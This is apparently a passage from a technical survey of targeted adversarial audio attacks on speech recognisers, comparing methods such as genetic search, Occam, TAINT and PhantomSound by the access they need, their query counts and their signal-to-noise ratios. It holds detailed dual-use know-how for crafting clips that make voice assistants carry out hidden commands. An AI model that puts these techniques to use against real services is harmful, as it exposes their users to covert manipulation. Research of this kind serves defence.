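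Attackers who have the model's weights can make a transcript begin however they like. Olivier and Raj adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to Whisper by replacing the CTC loss with cross-entropy. The first token was especially hard to change, and they solved this by doubling its weight in the loss. Across nine Whisper models, 53 to 100 per cent of attempts ended in an exact match, at average SNRs of 27 to 41 decibels. They used only 17 clips, so a single clip changes the success rate by almost six percentage points, and the differences between models mean little. They also say they count only clips above 30 decibels, but two of the reported averages are below that.

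The dependence between tokens also helps the attacker. Liu and colleagues could make a one-second sound replace the transcript of everything after it, because the decoder stops once it has produced the target and the end marker, leaving the rest untranscribed. This worked in 93.4 per cent of attempts on average over eight models, all of which generate text token by token. They report no such result for CTC models, where a short sound mainly affects the frames it occupies.

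The decoder's language model is probably a further obstacle for an attacker who sees only the transcript. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested four attacks built on CTC surrogates against a small Whisper model at an SNR of 20 decibels. The word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the model's 4 per cent on clean speech. The paper attributes this to the decoder, which uses the surrounding context to override sounds that the attack has corrupted. Some of the result could also be due to the attacks failing to transfer, since they were aimed at other networks. Either way, the transcript was almost unchanged, so an attacker reading only the text would have had very little information to guide the search.

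### Averaging over noisy copies

An attacker can recover a slope from a system that returns only labels by paying for more queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this to an image classifier. They made many copies of an image, added a little random noise to each and submitted them all. When the classifier returns only its top label, the score amounts to the share of copies that get the target label:

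$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\, C(x + \mu \delta_j) = t \,\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of copies, each δ is a random pattern and μ sets its strength. The bracket is 1 if the label is the target and 0 otherwise.

The two-frame recogniser shows why this helps. Its transcript changes from "b" to "a" when the probability of a passes 0.45. Suppose the noise shifts that probability by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every shift equally likely. A recording at 0.40 then yields "a" in 25 per cent of its noisy copies and one at 0.42 in 35 per cent, so the attacker can tell from the text alone that the second is closer. But recordings at 0.30 and 0.20 never yield "a", so both score zero and the attacker cannot tell which is closer. Averaging therefore helps only when the probability is within 0.1 of the threshold. For this reason Ilyas and colleagues start from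 an image that already has the target label and move it towards the original in small steps without losing that label.

The estimates are also rough, and with 50 copies they would put the recordings at 0.40 and 0.42 in the wrong order about one time in seven.

Ilyas and colleagues estimate a gradient from scores by adding random patterns to the whole image, rather than testing pixels one at a time, and averaging the patterns, each weighted by the score it produced. One estimate takes 50 patterns for an image of 268,203 numbers, more than three times as many as the 80,000 samples in five seconds of speech. Zheng and colleagues count the length of audio among the main difficulties, but they compare it with images only 28 or 32 pixels wide. When scores are available, the number of inputs alone does not seem to be the decisive obstacle.

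The same targeted attack problem became much more expensive as the classifier returned less:

| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label with its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only attack works the same way as the attack that sees the top label's probability, but it uses the averaged score in place of that probability. Each score takes 50 noisy copies, so a gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. The median query count rose 54-fold, so nearly all of the increase seems to come from replacing each probability with an average. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries for another image service, and at that rate 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500.

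Sentences would probably be harder still, because a noisy copy counts only if every character is right. Carlini and Wagner found that their finished clips lost the target transcript under random noise too weak to affect the recogniser's output on ordinary speech. Nearly all noisy copies of such a clip would miss the target, so the averaged score would be close to zero even though the attack had succeeded. Carlini and Wagner also made clips that withstood noise at −30 decibels, but the adversarial disturbance had to be about 10 decibels louder.

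## The grey-box attack that scores candidates with logits

Taori and colleagues took the genetic search that Alzantot and colleagues had run against a keyword spotter and applied it to DeepSpeech, which can output any text. They mainly changed the score, replacing the probability of a single word with the CTC loss of the target phrase. The attack also switches methods once the transcript almost matches the target.

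### The search, step by step

The program begins with identical copies of the carrier clip. Taori and colleagues used 100, according to the slides from their 2019 workshop talk. In each generation it submits every copy to DeepSpeech, computes the loss of the target phrase from the logits, and keeps the ten copies with the lowest loss. It then draws pairs of parents from those ten, using a softmax over the negative losses. Since the loss is the negative log of the target's probability, the formula simplifies:

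$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j}} = \frac{\Pr(t \mid y_i)}{\sum_j \Pr(t \mid y_j)}$$

A copy's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the probability that DeepSpeech assigns to the target phrase for that copy. Suppose two copies have losses of 30 and 27. Both probabilities are below one in a hundred billion, and neither transcript has to resemble the target, but the program picks the second copy 20 times as often as the first.

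A child takes about half of its samples from each parent, and the program then mutates it by adding random noise to some of the samples. Taori and colleagues pass the noise through a high-pass filter that removes everything below 7 kHz, because people hear high frequencies less well. A recording at 16,000 samples a second contains nothing above 8 kHz, so the filter leaves only a narrow band. The filter may do less than they intended, because in their pseudocode the program adds the filtered noise only at randomly chosen samples, which spreads its energy back over all frequencies. When the program mutates few samples, most of the added noise would be ordinary hiss.

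The share of samples that mutate, *p*, changes from one generation to the next according to a rule that Taori and colleagues call momentum mutation:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \alpha \, p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{\lvert s_{\text{now}} - s_{\text{before}} \rvert}$$

Here *s* is the best score in a generation, and α and β are constants. If the score barely changes, the fraction is large and the mutation rate rises. If the score keeps changing by the same amount Δ, *p* settles at β/((1−α)Δ), so a search that progresses half as fast eventually mutates twice as many samples. The higher rate is meant to help the search escape dead ends. At a low rate, a mutation that would help only in combination with others disappears within a few generations, before the others appear. The name is slightly misleading, since momentum in gradient descent carries over the direction of earlier steps and this rule carries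 over only a rate.

The second phase begins when the best copy's transcript is within two character edits of the target. By then only a few changes in a few places will help, and random mutation mostly adds noise. The program changes 100 randomly chosen samples of the best copy one at a time, measures how much each change affects the loss, and uses these finite differences to adjust those samples. This covers one sample in 800 of a five-second clip and takes about as many queries as one generation of the genetic search. If the transcript moves more than two edits from the target, the program returns to the genetic search.

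Taori and colleagues show some of the transcripts from one run, in which the carrier contained the words "and you know it" and the target was "hello world". The right-hand column gives the number of edits needed to turn each transcript into the target.

| Transcript | Edits from "hello world" |
|---|---|
| and you know it | 12 |
| nd he now | 9 |
| d he now | 9 |
| e now | 8 |
| a eloed | 8 |
| elorld | 5 |
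| heloworld | 2 |
| hello world | 0 |

The transcript first shrinks and then grows into the target. Taori and colleagues describe this as making the input similar to silence and then building up from there, which fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that an empty transcript is the easiest output to force. Twice in the table, the transcript changes while the edit distance stays the same. An attacker who saw only the text would have no reason to prefer "a eloed" to "e now", although "a eloed" already contains most of "hello" and the final "d".

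### Steps that need the logits

Removing the logits would affect some steps and not others:

| Step | What it uses | With the transcript alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the copies | CTC loss, from the logits | Most copies tie |
| Drawing parents | CTC loss | Close to a random draw |
| Crossover | Nothing from the recogniser | Unchanged |
| Filtered mutation | Nothing from the recogniser | Unchanged |
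| Adjusting the mutation rate | Change in the best loss | Often divides by zero |
| Deciding when to change phase | Transcript | Unchanged |
| Estimating slopes at 100 samples | 100 small changes in loss | Nearly every slope is zero |
| Deciding when to stop | Transcript | Unchanged |

Without the loss, the attack could still make random changes and check whether it has finished, but every step that tells a better copy from a worse one depends on the loss. An attacker could use edit distance instead in the first two rows, but the mutation rule would then fail in most generations, because the best edit distance would often stay the same, making the denominator zero. The second phase would fail almost completely.

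In principle, the attack needs only one number per query, the loss of a phrase that the caller names, rather than the whole table of logits. No ordinary speech service has a reason to return that loss, so in practice the attacker has to obtain the table and compute the loss from it.

In the 2018 paper, Taori and colleagues say they treat DeepSpeech as a black box because a real adversary would have access only to its text output. A page later, they write that they "only access the output logits of the model", which they could do because DeepSpeech ran on their own machine. The 2019 slides no longer mention a text-only attacker and define a black box as a system about which the attacker knows nothing "except for output logits", but they still name Google's and IBM's services as the kind of target that makes the work important.

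Taori and colleagues also switched DeepSpeech from its normal beam search, which follows 500 candidates at a time, to greedy decoding. Carlini and Wagner had made the same change, which a customer of a commercial service cannot make.

### Results on 100 clips

Taori and colleagues tested the attack on the first 100 clips of the Common Voice test set. For each clip, they made a target phrase from two different words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English, then ran the search for up to 3,000 generations. DeepSpeech output exactly the target phrase for 35 clips, 22 within the first 1,000 generations and 13 in the next 2,000. Taori and colleagues suggest that a few more generations could raise the success rate with some loss of audio quality, but at the pace of the last 2,000, it would take many more.

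With 100 copies per generation, a full run takes about 300,000 queries, the same figure Zheng and colleagues give. The slides list the cost of calls to a commercial interface as a problem for future work.

Taori and colleagues put more weight on a second figure, a text similarity of 89.25 per cent, arguing that a near miss can still count as a success because people and speech systems tolerate typing errors. This figure is generous because they divide the number of edits by the length of the original transcript, not the target. The average final distance was 2.3 edits, which implies that the original transcripts had about 21 characters. For an 11-character target such as "hello world", dividing by the target's length would lower the similarity to 79 per cent. On the published measure, a recogniser that output nothing would score nearly 50 per cent for that target.

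The average also includes the 35 of 100 clips that matched the target exactly, so the other 65 were about 3.5 edits away on average, or roughly a third of the characters in a phrase of that length. A voice assistant might still interpret "helo world" correctly, but it would be less likely to do so for a phrase with an error every three characters. The slides' remark that the algorithm "could almost always reach the target" is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

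Taori and colleagues report an average correlation of 94.6 per cent between the original and altered waveforms. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of ρ corresponds to a signal-to-noise power ratio of ρ²/(1−ρ²), which here is about 8.5, or 9 decibels. By the same conversion, the 99.9 per cent they list for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack is about 27 decibels. Neither measure comes from listening tests, and part of the noise is at frequencies people hear poorly, so they may notice it less than 9 decibels suggests.

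### Two words as a sentence

This attack counts as sentence-level under the definition used here because it deals with the open-ended output that keyword attacks avoid. DeepSpeech spells out each phrase character by character instead of choosing from a list, and the 1,000 words used to build the targets allow 999,000 ordered pairs. The sources describe the targets differently. The slides call the work a genetic attack "on sentences", while the paper's comparison with earlier work lists its targets as two-word phrases and reserves "single sentence" for Carlini and Wagner's.

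It does not show that the method works at the length of an ordinary command. Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, reran the attack, which they call grey-box at best, on 100 Common Voice clips, with targets ranging from two words to one word more than the original sentence. The attack barely reduced the distance between the clips' transcripts and the targets, which was about five or six words before the attack and averaged 5.0 after it. This may not have been a fair trial. Khare and colleagues do not state how many generations they allowed, and the resulting clips correlated with the originals at 0.99, which suggests that the search had added little noise. Their own method ran for at most 50 generations.

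Zheng and colleagues ran the attack for longer, with up to 200,000 queries on speech and 100,000 on songs. Their targets were ten everyday commands of two to five words, such as "play music" and "navigate to my home". The attack succeeded on one of the ten clips in each of three sets of recordings. From Taori and colleagues' own results, one would expect a success rate of 22 to 35 per cent for runs of that length. Thirty clips is a small sample, but the other rerun also fell short. In *A Black-Box Speech Adversarial Attack Method Based on Enhanced Neural Predictors* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues similarly describe the attack as limited to one or two words and therefore less practical.

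If the recogniser uses a language model, two random words are a harder target than two related ones, because the decoder favours likelier phrases. The test used greedy decoding, which does not use a language model, so it did not measure this difficulty.

### Selective gradient estimation

The first large improvement came soon after the 2020 survey. In *Towards query-efficient adversarial attacks against automatic speech recognition systems*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) also attacked DeepSpeech, using clips from Common Voice and LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They report raising the success rate from 35 to 98 per cent while cutting queries by 66 per cent, which would leave about 100,000 queries if the starting point was 300,000.

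The attack estimates gradients from the start instead of beginning with a genetic search. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), a survey, divides the method into four parts: estimating gradients for a small batch of audio samples in each round, using momentum in the updates, selecting which samples to test, and adapting the batch size. Because each round tests only a small batch, the work per round does not depend on the length of the clip. The selection draws on earlier rounds, so the attack can return to samples that have already proved useful. Taori and colleagues estimated gradients only after their genetic search had nearly finished, and they chose 100 samples at random each time.

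Each of these parts needs the loss. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say the attack requires "limited access to the output probabilities", which is less than a white-box attacker has but far more than the output text alone. Zheng and colleagues, who share four members with that group, list the attack as needing prediction scores.

Results from Zheng and colleagues also give reason for some caution about the improvement. In the same test where the genetic attack succeeded on 3 clips out of 30, selective gradient estimation succeeded on 19: four of ten songs, seven of ten LibriSpeech clips and eight of ten from Common Voice. The average SNR was about 18 decibels. This is much better than the genetic attack but well short of 98 per cent, even though the testers were running their own method and knew how to use it. The query limit and the choice of commands may each explain part of the gap. Their overview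 lists about 300,000 queries for both attacks, which is inconsistent with a saving of 66 per cent unless that figure is an upper limit.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first examined which samples are worth testing. They plotted the gradient of the CTC loss over a two-second clip for three targets, including "OK Google". Most samples had a gradient near zero, and only 5 per cent had one at least 80 per cent as steep as the steepest. If that holds generally, a random draw of 100 samples contains about five of the most useful ones, and querying the other 95 yields mostly noise.

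Testing a whole group of samples with one query is cheaper than testing them one by one. The program shifts every sample in a group *B* by the same small amount ε and measures the change in the loss *L*:

$$G(B) = \frac{L\left(x + \epsilon \sum_{i \in B} e_i\right) - L(x)}{\epsilon}$$

For small shifts, this is approximately the sum of the individual slopes. A group with a large sum probably contains important samples. A group with a sum near zero can contain them too, because slopes of +3 and −3 cancel.

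To find the good groups, Wang, Zhang and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the set of all samples in the clip. The program splits it at random into smaller sets, tests a few random groups from each, and gives each set the average slope of its groups as a score. It then decides which set to split next by computing

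$$V_k = \frac{S_k}{\sum_i S_i} + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \log N_{\text{parent}}}{N_k}}$$

where *S* is a set's score and *N* the number of times the program has visited it. The first term favours sets that have scored well, and the second favours sets that the program has rarely tried. New scores pass back up the tree and update the larger sets. The process repeats until the program has collected enough small sets of promising samples.

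The program still has to decide whether to raise or lower each chosen sample. It divides the samples into subsets and tests each subset once, which gave the right direction for more than 80 per cent of the samples. It also retests the samples that have moved most in recent rounds, assuming they will stay important. Wang, Zhang and colleagues criticise selective gradient estimation on this point because the important samples change as the clip changes, so late in an attack a choice based on earlier rounds works little better than a random one.

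They tested their attack on 200 two-second clips, half from LibriSpeech and half from Common Voice, and counted any attack that used more than 300,000 queries as a failure. It succeeded on 98 per cent of the LibriSpeech clips and 99 per cent of the Common Voice clips. Compared with the best earlier methods, it used 27 per cent fewer queries on average and had a 31 per cent higher SNR. The other gradient-based methods they ran also reached their targets, but with SNRs below 18 decibels. The attack by Taori and colleagues usually failed to reach its target within the query limit.

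In one of their side experiments, with 50,000 queries, a version that picked samples at random succeeded on 71 per cent of clips, and the tree search raised this to 79 per cent. The random version succeeded about twice as often as Taori and colleagues' attack while using a sixth of the queries. The clips were shorter and the phrases were common ones, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, more of the gain seems to have come from following estimated gradients throughout than from the tree search's choice of samples.

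Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used longer targets. Besides "hello world" and "open the door", they tried "ask capital one to make a credit card payment", which has 45 characters to fit into the 100 frames of a two-second clip. As the targets grew, the number of queries rose much more slowly for the tree search than for the other methods. These targets justify the term "sentence-level" better than any pair of random words, although the recogniser was again DeepSpeech.

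Added noise or a small shift in time easily stops the resulting clips from working. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the disturbance lacking the short-term smoothness of natural speech. They tried to strengthen the clips by averaging the loss over randomly shifted and noisy versions and by limiting the disturbance to frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz. Taori and colleagues had instead put their noise above 7 kHz, where people are less likely to hear it. The strengthened clips withstood these changes better but took more queries, and the word error rate stayed high when noise and a time shift were combined.

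### The scores these attacks still need

The three attacks were all aimed at DeepSpeech, and they differ much more in efficiency than in access:

| Attack | What it needs from the recogniser | Reported success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (2018) | Logits, plus the text for two checks | 35% | Up to about 300,000 |
| Selective gradient estimation (2021) | Output probabilities | 98% | 66% fewer |
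| Monte Carlo tree search (2022) | Logits, plus the text to know when to stop | 98–99% | 27% fewer than the best earlier methods |

Logits and output probabilities are interchangeable here, because the CTC loss depends only on the normalised values.

By 2022, an attacker with access to a CTC recogniser's output distribution could make it produce a chosen phrase almost every time. The low success rate that made the 2018 attack look marginal came largely from its search method. Testing samples in groups saves queries only because each query returns a slope. Text alone rarely provides one, so the savings do not carry over to a service that returns only text.

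A confidence score would not help much either. The score that Google or Microsoft returns describes only the transcript the service produced, so it does not directly measure how likely "hello world" was unless that was the transcript. These attacks need to score a phrase that the recogniser has not chosen, which requires the output distribution or something computed from it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method's reliance on the CTC loss makes it difficult to use against commercial systems that return only decoded text, and they leave an efficient attack that uses only the output text to future work. Zhang and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2025. Zheng and colleagues had already published an attack that used only the text a year before Wang, Zhang and colleagues' paper.

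## Searching with the transcript alone

In 2018, Khare and colleagues tried to evolve audio that a speech recognizer would transcribe as a chosen sentence, using only the recognizer's transcripts. Taori and colleagues had ranked candidate clips by CTC loss, but Khare and colleagues ranked them by the edit distance between the transcript and the target text, which any customer of a speech service can calculate. The table in the 2020 survey omits this attack.

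### Evolving audio by edit distance

The program starts with 100 copies of the carrier, adds light random noise to each and submits them to the recogniser. It then scores each copy by the edit distance from its transcript to the target. A second score, the distance between the copy's mel-frequency cepstral coefficients and the carrier's, roughly measures how different the two sound.

Khare and colleagues compared copies by dominance instead of adding the two scores together. Under this rule, one copy beats another only if it is no worse on either score. Suppose copy A is 5 edits from the target with a feature distance of 10, copy B is 7 edits away with a distance of 12, and copy C is 3 edits away with a distance of 20. A beats B, but neither A nor C beats the other, so both are worth keeping. The program pairs up good copies and mixes each pair into three children: an even average and two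 that lean towards one parent. It then adds fresh noise to a few samples and passes the best 30 clips on to the next generation.

The feature score limits the noise, but it may also hinder the search. When many copies produce the same transcript, their edit distances tie, so the copy with the smallest feature distance from the carrier ranks highest. Noise that was about to change the transcript in the right direction therefore counts against a copy as much as useless noise.

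The tests ran on DeepSpeech and Kaldi, with the same 100 clips and targets as the rerun of Taori and colleagues' attack. Khare and colleagues report mean "word error rates", but these are evidently counts of wrong words, since they describe how many words the transcripts are from their targets. Their table gives 2.14 and 1.5 for DeepSpeech, depending on how the program picked parents, and 3.33 for Kaldi either way. Their text gives 1.0 for DeepSpeech and 1.83 for Kaldi, without explaining the difference.

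The original sentences had about five words. If the target lengths were spread evenly from two to six words, the average was about four, and a recogniser that output nothing would be about four words away from the target. According to the table, the Kaldi result is barely better than outputting nothing, while DeepSpeech got roughly half of the words right. The text reports much better results for both.

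Neither version gives an exact-match rate to compare with the 35 per cent of Taori and colleagues. Of the three published examples, only "a cat" came out exactly. The target "all of these" came out as "all of these shapes", and "that I love you" came out as "I love". Using edit distance clearly moves a transcript towards a chosen phrase, at least on DeepSpeech.

### Working backwards from the target

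Zheng and colleagues published the attack that closed most of this gap in 2021. They called it Occam, after the razor, because it needs so little information. (A companion attack, NI-Occam, submits no queries at all and relies on a local model.) They wrote the problem as

$$\min_{x'} L(x') = \begin{cases} D(x', x) & \text{if } C(x') = t \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *x* is the carrier, *x′* is a candidate clip, *C* gives the recogniser's transcript, *t* is the target text and *D* measures how far the candidate is from the carrier. A clip that produces the wrong text has an infinite score, however close the text is. An edit distance of one is as bad as an edit distance of twenty.

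This looks worse than Khare and colleagues' score, because nearly every possible clip scores infinity, which gives the search no direction. The attack avoids the problem by starting with a recording that the service already transcribes as the target, made by having text-to-speech software read the target phrase. The search then only has to move this recording towards the carrier without losing the transcript. Ilyas and colleagues had started their label-only attack on images in the same way.

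The score is smooth within the region where the attack succeeds. The attacker can calculate it without querying the service, since it depends only on two recordings that the attacker holds. The program can therefore discard a candidate that has moved away from the carrier without submitting it. Each query reveals only whether the transcript still matches.

The program first blends the spoken command with the carrier, using binary search to find roughly the largest share of carrier at which the service still outputs the target. If the command and the carrier are equally loud and otherwise unrelated, an even mix has an SNR of 3 decibels, and a mix with 70 per cent carrier has about 7.4.

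Blending alone soon reaches a limit because it turns down every part of the command equally, including the parts that matter most for recognition. The rest of the search uses an evolution strategy. At each step, the program shifts the current clip slightly towards the carrier and adds random noise. If the new clip is closer to the carrier and the service still outputs the target, the new clip replaces the current one. The program also keeps a separate variance for each audio sample and raises it where past successful changes were large, so later noise concentrates on those samples.

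### Evolving one block at a time

This kind of search works well with a few hundred variables, but a speech clip has tens of thousands of samples, and a random change to all of them will almost always break the transcript somewhere. Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the samples into blocks. The program changes one block while holding the others at their best values so far, submits the whole clip, and after a number of attempts moves on to the next block.

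Samples that affect each other should be in the same block so that they change together, but the attacker doesn't know which samples these are. The program can group samples in four ways: in fixed groups that preserve their order in time, at random, with others of similar variance, or with others of very different variance. It more often chooses the groupings that have brought the largest gains. It also tries doubling and halving the number of blocks, and switches when one of these does better.

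A comparison with the "evolutionary attack" in the results below suggests that the blocks matter a great deal. That attack is otherwise similar, with the same kind of evolution strategy, but it searches the whole clip at once.

Zheng and colleagues ran Occam and five other decision-based methods, most of them developed for images, on the services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. The targets were the same ten short commands as in their tests of the grey-box attacks. Each clip took 30,000 queries, except on Google's service, where the limit was 10,000. They also ran all six methods on DeepSpeech, with the query limits of the grey-box tests. These are the average SNRs, in decibels:

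| Search method | Five commercial services | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 8.53 | 5.41 |
| Opt-attack | 6.17 | 2.61 |
| Evolutionary attack | 7.11 | 0.85 |
| HopSkipJump | 6.33 | 3.20 |
| Differential evolution | 6.37 | −0.73 |
| Occam | 14.37 | 12.65 |

On the commercial services, Occam's perturbations had less than a fifth of the power of the evolutionary attack's, and about a quarter of the power of those from the boundary attack, the next best method. Occam's signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 10.74 decibels on Microsoft's service to 17.84 on Alibaba's.

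### Ten out of ten by construction

All six methods succeeded on all ten commands on every service. Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix that the first clip already produces the target, and the search never accepts one that doesn't. The success rate was therefore fixed before the search began. It could fall below 100 per cent only if the service failed to understand the synthetic voice, which is unlikely for a command like "play music".

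The main result of an attack like Occam is how much disturbance remains in the clip when the queries run out. An attacker could stop Occam after a hundred queries and still have a clip that works, but the spoken command would be easy to hear in it. Occam uses 30,000 queries to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 decibels, and each further decibel takes more queries than the last. This ratio does not measure how often people still hear the command.

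Attacks that use scores run in the opposite direction. They start at the unmodified carrier and add noise until the target appears or the queries run out, so they can fail outright. The two score-based attacks in the DeepSpeech test failed on many of the 30 clips, but their average SNRs were above 18 decibels. Occam succeeded on all 30, at 12.65 decibels. The attacker without the output distribution therefore ended up with about four times as much disturbance, relative to the carrier, as one who had it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the average for the score-based attacks probably leaves out the hardest clips, on which they failed.

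Surprisingly, Occam did better on the commercial services than on DeepSpeech, with far fewer queries. This is probably because a better recogniser can pick out a command when music covers more of it, so successful clips can be closer to the carrier. If so, a service that copes well with background noise is an easier target for this kind of search. The other methods all did much worse than Occam on both kinds of target, but they too did better on the commercial services.

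### Sixty phrases

Some attacks can produce only phrases prepared in advance, which a test of ten commands might not reveal. Zheng and colleagues therefore made 60 more clips, each with a new target, using 30,000 queries per clip on Alibaba's service. All 60 worked, at an average of 17.27 decibels.

The targets were two to five words long, and within this narrow range longer ones were no harder. The published SNRs average 15.6 decibels for the 25 phrases of two or three words and 18.5 for the 35 phrases of four or five. The score-based attacks, by contrast, needed more queries as the target grew. Occam gets the whole phrase from text-to-speech software, so it doesn't have to build it letter by letter. This test doesn't show whether a sentence of fifteen words would also be no harder. The command would then cover most of a short carrier, and one misheard word would make a candidate fail.

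The results for individual phrases vary much more than their length explains. "What time is it" reached 38 decibels and "how old are you" only 9, though both have four words. "Turn on the window" and "turn off the window" came out at 10.6 and 9.1 decibels, against 25 for "turn on the TV". A language model in the service could explain part of this variation, because it would favour common requests over strange ones and so make the common ones easier for the attacker to produce, but it wouldn't explain the low figure for "how old are you", which is a common question. The paper gives one clip per phrase, and the carrier may matter as much as the words.

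### Estimating the direction over a call

Simple audio processing stops most of Occam's clips from working. In tests on Alibaba's service, Zheng and colleagues replaced each sample with the average of itself and its two neighbours, and only two clips in ten still worked. None worked after they reduced the sampling rate to 12,000 samples a second and then restored it.

Internet calls distort audio much more than that. In *When Evil Calls* (2022), Liu, Yu and colleagues examined five conferencing programs (Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet) and found lossy compression, filters that weaken the lowest and highest frequencies, noise suppression, and random variation from one transmission to the next. They then ran Occam through a Zoom call to Google's speech service. All ten clips still produced the target transcript, but the average SNR was 9.42 decibels, compared with the 15.33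 that Zheng and colleagues had reported without a call. The carriers and commands may have differed between the two tests, so the call may not account for the whole drop.

Their own attack, TAINT, has the same objective as Occam, except that the clip passes through the call before reaching the recogniser. It also starts from synthetic speech of the command, placed in the carrier where the surrounding sound masks it best. Occam searches by trying random variations and keeping the good ones, whereas TAINT estimates a gradient with Sign-OPT, a method that Cheng and others had developed for images.

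The method treats the disturbance as a direction θ and a distance. For any direction, let *g* be the shortest distance from the carrier at which the recogniser outputs the target:

$$g(\theta) = \min \{\, \lambda > 0 : C(x + \lambda \theta) = t \,\}$$

Here θ has length one. Like the distance to the nearest mistranscription, *g* changes smoothly with the direction, so an attacker can follow its slope:

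$$\hat{\nabla} g = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{sign}\big( g(\theta + \epsilon u_q) - g(\theta) \big) \, u_q$$

Each *u* is a random vector, ε is a small number and *Q* is the number of vectors the program tries. Finding the exact value of *g* takes several queries, but the formula uses only the sign of the change in *g*, which takes one query per vector. The program submits a clip in the new direction at the old distance. If the transcript is still the target, the new direction needs no more disturbance than the old one, and the sign is −1. Otherwise it is +1.

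This takes one query for each random vector, while the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 50. However, each query shows only whether a direction is better, not by how much.

A single result can also be unreliable over a call, since the same clip may be transcribed as the target on one transmission and as something else on the next. TAINT therefore reuses part of its earlier gradient estimates, with a correction for how the estimate has changed, and limits the disturbance to frequencies that calls transmit.

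TAINT succeeded with all ten commands on the services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, over each of the five programs, using at most 1,500 queries per clip. The average SNR was 16.7 decibels on Google's service and 10.5 on IBM's, with the other two in between. The targets were as short as Occam's, with a wake word such as "OK Google" and phrases of two to five words such as "login PayPal" and "navigate to my home". As with Occam, the search starts from a clip that already works, so the SNRs are more informative than the success rate.

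Some of the improvement probably comes from the carriers. Liu and colleagues used sounds a listener might hear in a meeting, and found that sirens and aircraft noise cover speech best because they are loud across a wide range of frequencies for a long time. A song leaves more gaps. A loud carrier also raises the SNR without making the disturbance quieter.

Fewer clips worked on poorer connections. On Microsoft's service over Zoom, all ten worked down to a bandwidth of 800 kilobits a second with 2 per cent of packets lost, but only five worked at 400 kilobits a second with 6 per cent lost.

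### Building the target from phonemes

In 2023, Guo and colleagues started from the problem that a speech recogniser may return nothing for a wide range of audio between two spoken commands. When they mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward" and sent the result to Google's speech service, it returned no text. Image attacks don't have this problem because an image classifier always chooses some label. Occam can ignore it because it stays in the region where the transcript is the target and treats an empty response like any other failure.

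The PhantomSound attack starts from the carrier and moves its transcript toward the target in small steps. It uses a library of 453 speech snippets, each 50 to 300 milliseconds long and roughly corresponding to a single phoneme. It adds a snippet to the carrier at random and checks the transcript. If the character error rate against the target has fallen, it keeps the snippet and looks for another. In one example, "stop" becomes "stopwhat", then "stalk what", "back what" and finally "backward".

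The score is essentially the one that Khare and colleagues used, but the candidates are pieces of real speech. Faint noise on scattered samples usually leaves the transcript unchanged, so the edit distance stays the same. A piece of real speech is big enough to change a letter or a word, so more queries return something useful. The disturbance is also louder, and the program then reduces it with the same gradient estimates as TAINT. Guo and colleagues save further queries by reusing each estimate until the transcript changes, instead of discarding it after one step.

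The attack is targeted, though with a much narrower sort of target. Guo and colleagues designed it to play over a person's own spoken command, and the published examples each change a single word:

| Spoken command | Target | Queries, by service |
|---|---|---|
| "turn right" | "turn left" | 1,128 to 1,895 |
| "kitchen lights off" | "kitchen lights on" | 857 to 1,754 |
| "call mom" | "call 911" | 1,125 and 1,421; failed on two services |
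| "read my message" | "delete my message" | 1,436 to 2,342 |

The targets are two or three words long, so they meet the definition of a sentence-level attack. But the speaker supplies all but one of the words, so the search has to find only the remaining one. This makes the task closer to the keyword attacks than the form of the output suggests, although the recogniser can output any text.

PhantomSound succeeded in 68 per cent of all targeted attempts, with about 1,500 queries. Unlike Occam, it can fail, because it starts from audio that is not yet transcribed as the target. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the limited length and variety of their phonemes. They acknowledge that the attack cannot guarantee success for every input and target, and that it could not substantially change a very long sentence.

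It and TAINT each use a twentieth as many queries as Occam. The attack in *ALIF* (2024) needs even fewer, at most 50 per clip, and works on linguistic features instead of raw audio samples.

### Giving up the chosen text

Zheng and colleagues also ran Occam as an untargeted attack on their five commercial services. After 200 queries it had succeeded on every clip, with an average SNR of 32 decibels. The evolutionary attack without blocks reached 31 decibels, so using blocks made little difference, although it had helped greatly when the target text was fixed.

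NP-Attack, by Biolková and Nguyen, is also untargeted and uses only transcripts. It looks for the direction in which the smallest disturbance changes the text, and it tries to save queries by learning from each one.

The program picks some random directions and measures the distance for each by increasing the disturbance in steps until the transcript changes, then narrowing down the exact point. It uses these measurements to train a small neural network that predicts the distance for any direction. The attacker can calculate this network's gradients exactly, so the program can search for a direction with a short predicted distance without querying the recogniser. It then measures the true distance for the best candidates, adds them to the training data, retrains the network and repeats. The network only has to predict one number per direction for a single recording, so it needs far less data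 than a surrogate that has to imitate a whole recogniser.

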